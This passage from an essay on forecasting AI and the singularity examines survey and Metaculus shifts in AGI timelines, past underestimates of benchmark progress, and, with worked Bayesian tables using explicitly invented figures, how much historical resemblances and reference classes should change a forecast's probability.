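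Someone forecasting how much computing power $1,000 will buy in 2040 can cite these tests. A singularity forecast adds that this computing power will produce human-level AI, and that a break in history will follow. No hindcast of prices has tested either claim. The method also assumes that the usual rate will continue, so its success does not support a forecast that the rate will soar.

### When caution was the mistake

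Forecasters can also be too cautious, as they have often been about AI in the 2020s. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters' median was about 13 per cent, but the best system scored 50. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

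In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. *AI 2027*, however, predicted faster gains on some tests than occurred. A forecaster who underestimates test scores may also still be right about AGI if the tests leave out much of what people do at work. But expecting less than enthusiasts do has not reliably produced accurate forecasts in this field.

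Cautious people may also go wrong because, as Tetlock and colleagues note, most people underestimate how quickly small risks add up. For example, an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century, if the years are independent.

AI researchers' forecasts for AGI moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2022, respondents gave 2060 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, they gave 2047. But when asked in the 2023 survey about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the question.

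In 2020, the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the median date was about 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032. The median for a weaker definition of general AI was then August 2028. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, and its superforecasters gave 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

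We would expect forecasters who respond to evidence to move their dates in both directions. If the date always moved later, they could foresee the next delay and should already have allowed for it. But a survey answer that moves by 13 years within about a year was never accurate to within a few years, which is a reason not to rely on any one year.

### What a resemblance is worth

Critics who cite Marx, Adams or Teilhard argue that past forecasts with some suspect feature failed, that singularity forecasts share it, and that they will therefore probably fail too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far this reasoning should lower one's confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecast has a 20 per cent chance of coming true. Suppose also that a suspect feature, such as a tone of destiny, appears in 90 per cent of forecasts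 that fail and 60 per cent of those that succeed. Among 1,000 such forecasts, the numbers would be:

| | Come true | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Forecasts with the suspect feature | 120 | 720 | 840 |

Of the 840 forecasts with the feature, 120 come true, so a forecast's chance of coming true falls from 20 per cent to about 14. The feature appears in 90 per cent of failures but makes only a modest difference because it also appears in most successes. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, it would have to be nearly five times as common among failures as among successes. A critic who gives only the 90 per cent figure omits the share of successes with the feature, which is needed to judge how much the feature matters.

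Nobody knows how often singularity forecasts fail, partly because books about failed prophecy seldom include successful forecasts. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight and published it in 1903, believed that humanity was destined to spread through the cosmos and reach perfection there. A critic in 1910 could have dismissed his forecasts of space travel as religion presented as science. People reached orbit in 1961, though the perfection he predicted has not come about. In 1965 Gordon Moore extended a trend from a handful of data points to predict that the number of components on a chip would grow about a thousandfold within ten years, and chipmakers came close.

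These two cases do not show how common such successes are. To estimate that, researchers would need to list bold forecasts without knowing their outcomes, and mark the suspect features before checking the results. The database of AI predictions could not provide this because it had failures but no successes to compare them with.

The 20 per cent starting point is also disputable because it depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison with the new forecast. In the study of nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues counted 5 changes in 42 cases over 25 years, or 12 per cent, because they asked only about terrorist groups and countries that might plausibly build a bomb. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries on both occasions, the same five changes would have given a rate of about 1 per cent. Both rates are valid, but a forecaster who used the lower one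 for Pakistan would have badly underestimated its chance of building a bomb.

The range of possible starting points is even wider for a singularity forecast. A critic may compare it with predictions of the end of history, almost none of which came true. A supporter may compare it with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computers and communication, about 80 per cent of which came true. Armstrong and Sotala point out that Kurzweil himself does the same when he puts AI in the same class as other computing trends. The next table applies the same suspect feature to different starting points. The 2 per cent figure for predictions of the end of history is invented.

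| Reference class | Starting chance | Chance after the suspect feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of history | 2% | 1.3% |
| The invented example | 20% | 14% |
| Kahn and Wiener's whole list | 45% | 35% |
| Their forecasts for computers and communication | 80% | 73% |

The choice of reference class changes the estimated probability far more than the historical resemblance does, so much of the argument about whether the singularity is "like" Marxism or "like" Moore's law is about the starting probability. One remedy is to split the forecast into parts and find a suitable reference class for each. The price of computing belongs with the technologies in the hindcasts. The arrival of human-level AI has a much weaker set of comparisons, and a runaway feedback loop between machines has almost none. A forecast that requires all three can be no more probable than the least probable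 of them.

Critics can also count the same evidence twice. In the example, a second feature with the same percentages would lower the chance from 14 to 10 per cent only if it were independent of the first. A tone of destiny, a promise of immortality and a belief in a final stage of history often appear together, so someone who finds all three has learned little more than someone who finds one.

### Features that deserve more weight

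Flaws that affect whether a forecast has any support, such as a missing mechanism, should lower confidence more than a tone of destiny does. Moore's law worked in the hindcasts without information about why each cost was falling, and a well-measured trend can be enough evidence for a forecast over ten or twenty years. A forecast that runs much further than the data, or that expects the trend to bend sharply upwards, needs a causal explanation because the past pattern alone gives no reason to expect it.

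Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the mechanism is "grind" or "insight". Grind is steady work by many people, which managers can estimate fairly well. Insight is a new idea of unknown difficulty, like the proof of a famous conjecture, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when such a proof will come. Forecasters who say AI will arrive when computers match the brain assume that only grind remains, and they have to defend that assumption. It looks more plausible than it did in 2012, because much of the progress since then has come from larger models, more data and more computing power, but nobody has shown that grind alone is enough.

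A forecast with no date or other test has a different kind of fault, because it cannot be shown to be wrong. It is never counted as a failure, so it can look better than a dated forecast that missed by three years. It may still be true, but the fact that no one has refuted it is not evidence for it. A forecaster can make a forecast testable without committing to one year, by giving a probability for each decade or by stating what should have happened by 2030 if the theory is right.

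Reinterpreting a forecast to rescue it from failure should count most heavily against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the forecasts that eventually fail have been rescued this way, but only a tenth of those that succeed. Finding such a rescue would lower a forecast's chance of success from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The gap between the two rates is plausible because someone whose prediction has come true has less need to change what it meant.

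Changing a forecast differs from this kind of repair when the forecaster admits the miss and gives something up because of it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did so after grading *AI 2027*, while Kurzweil often reinterpreted his predictions instead. Gardner and Tetlock praise weather forecasters, who are among the best calibrated professionals, for making explicit predictions and revising them when the results come in.
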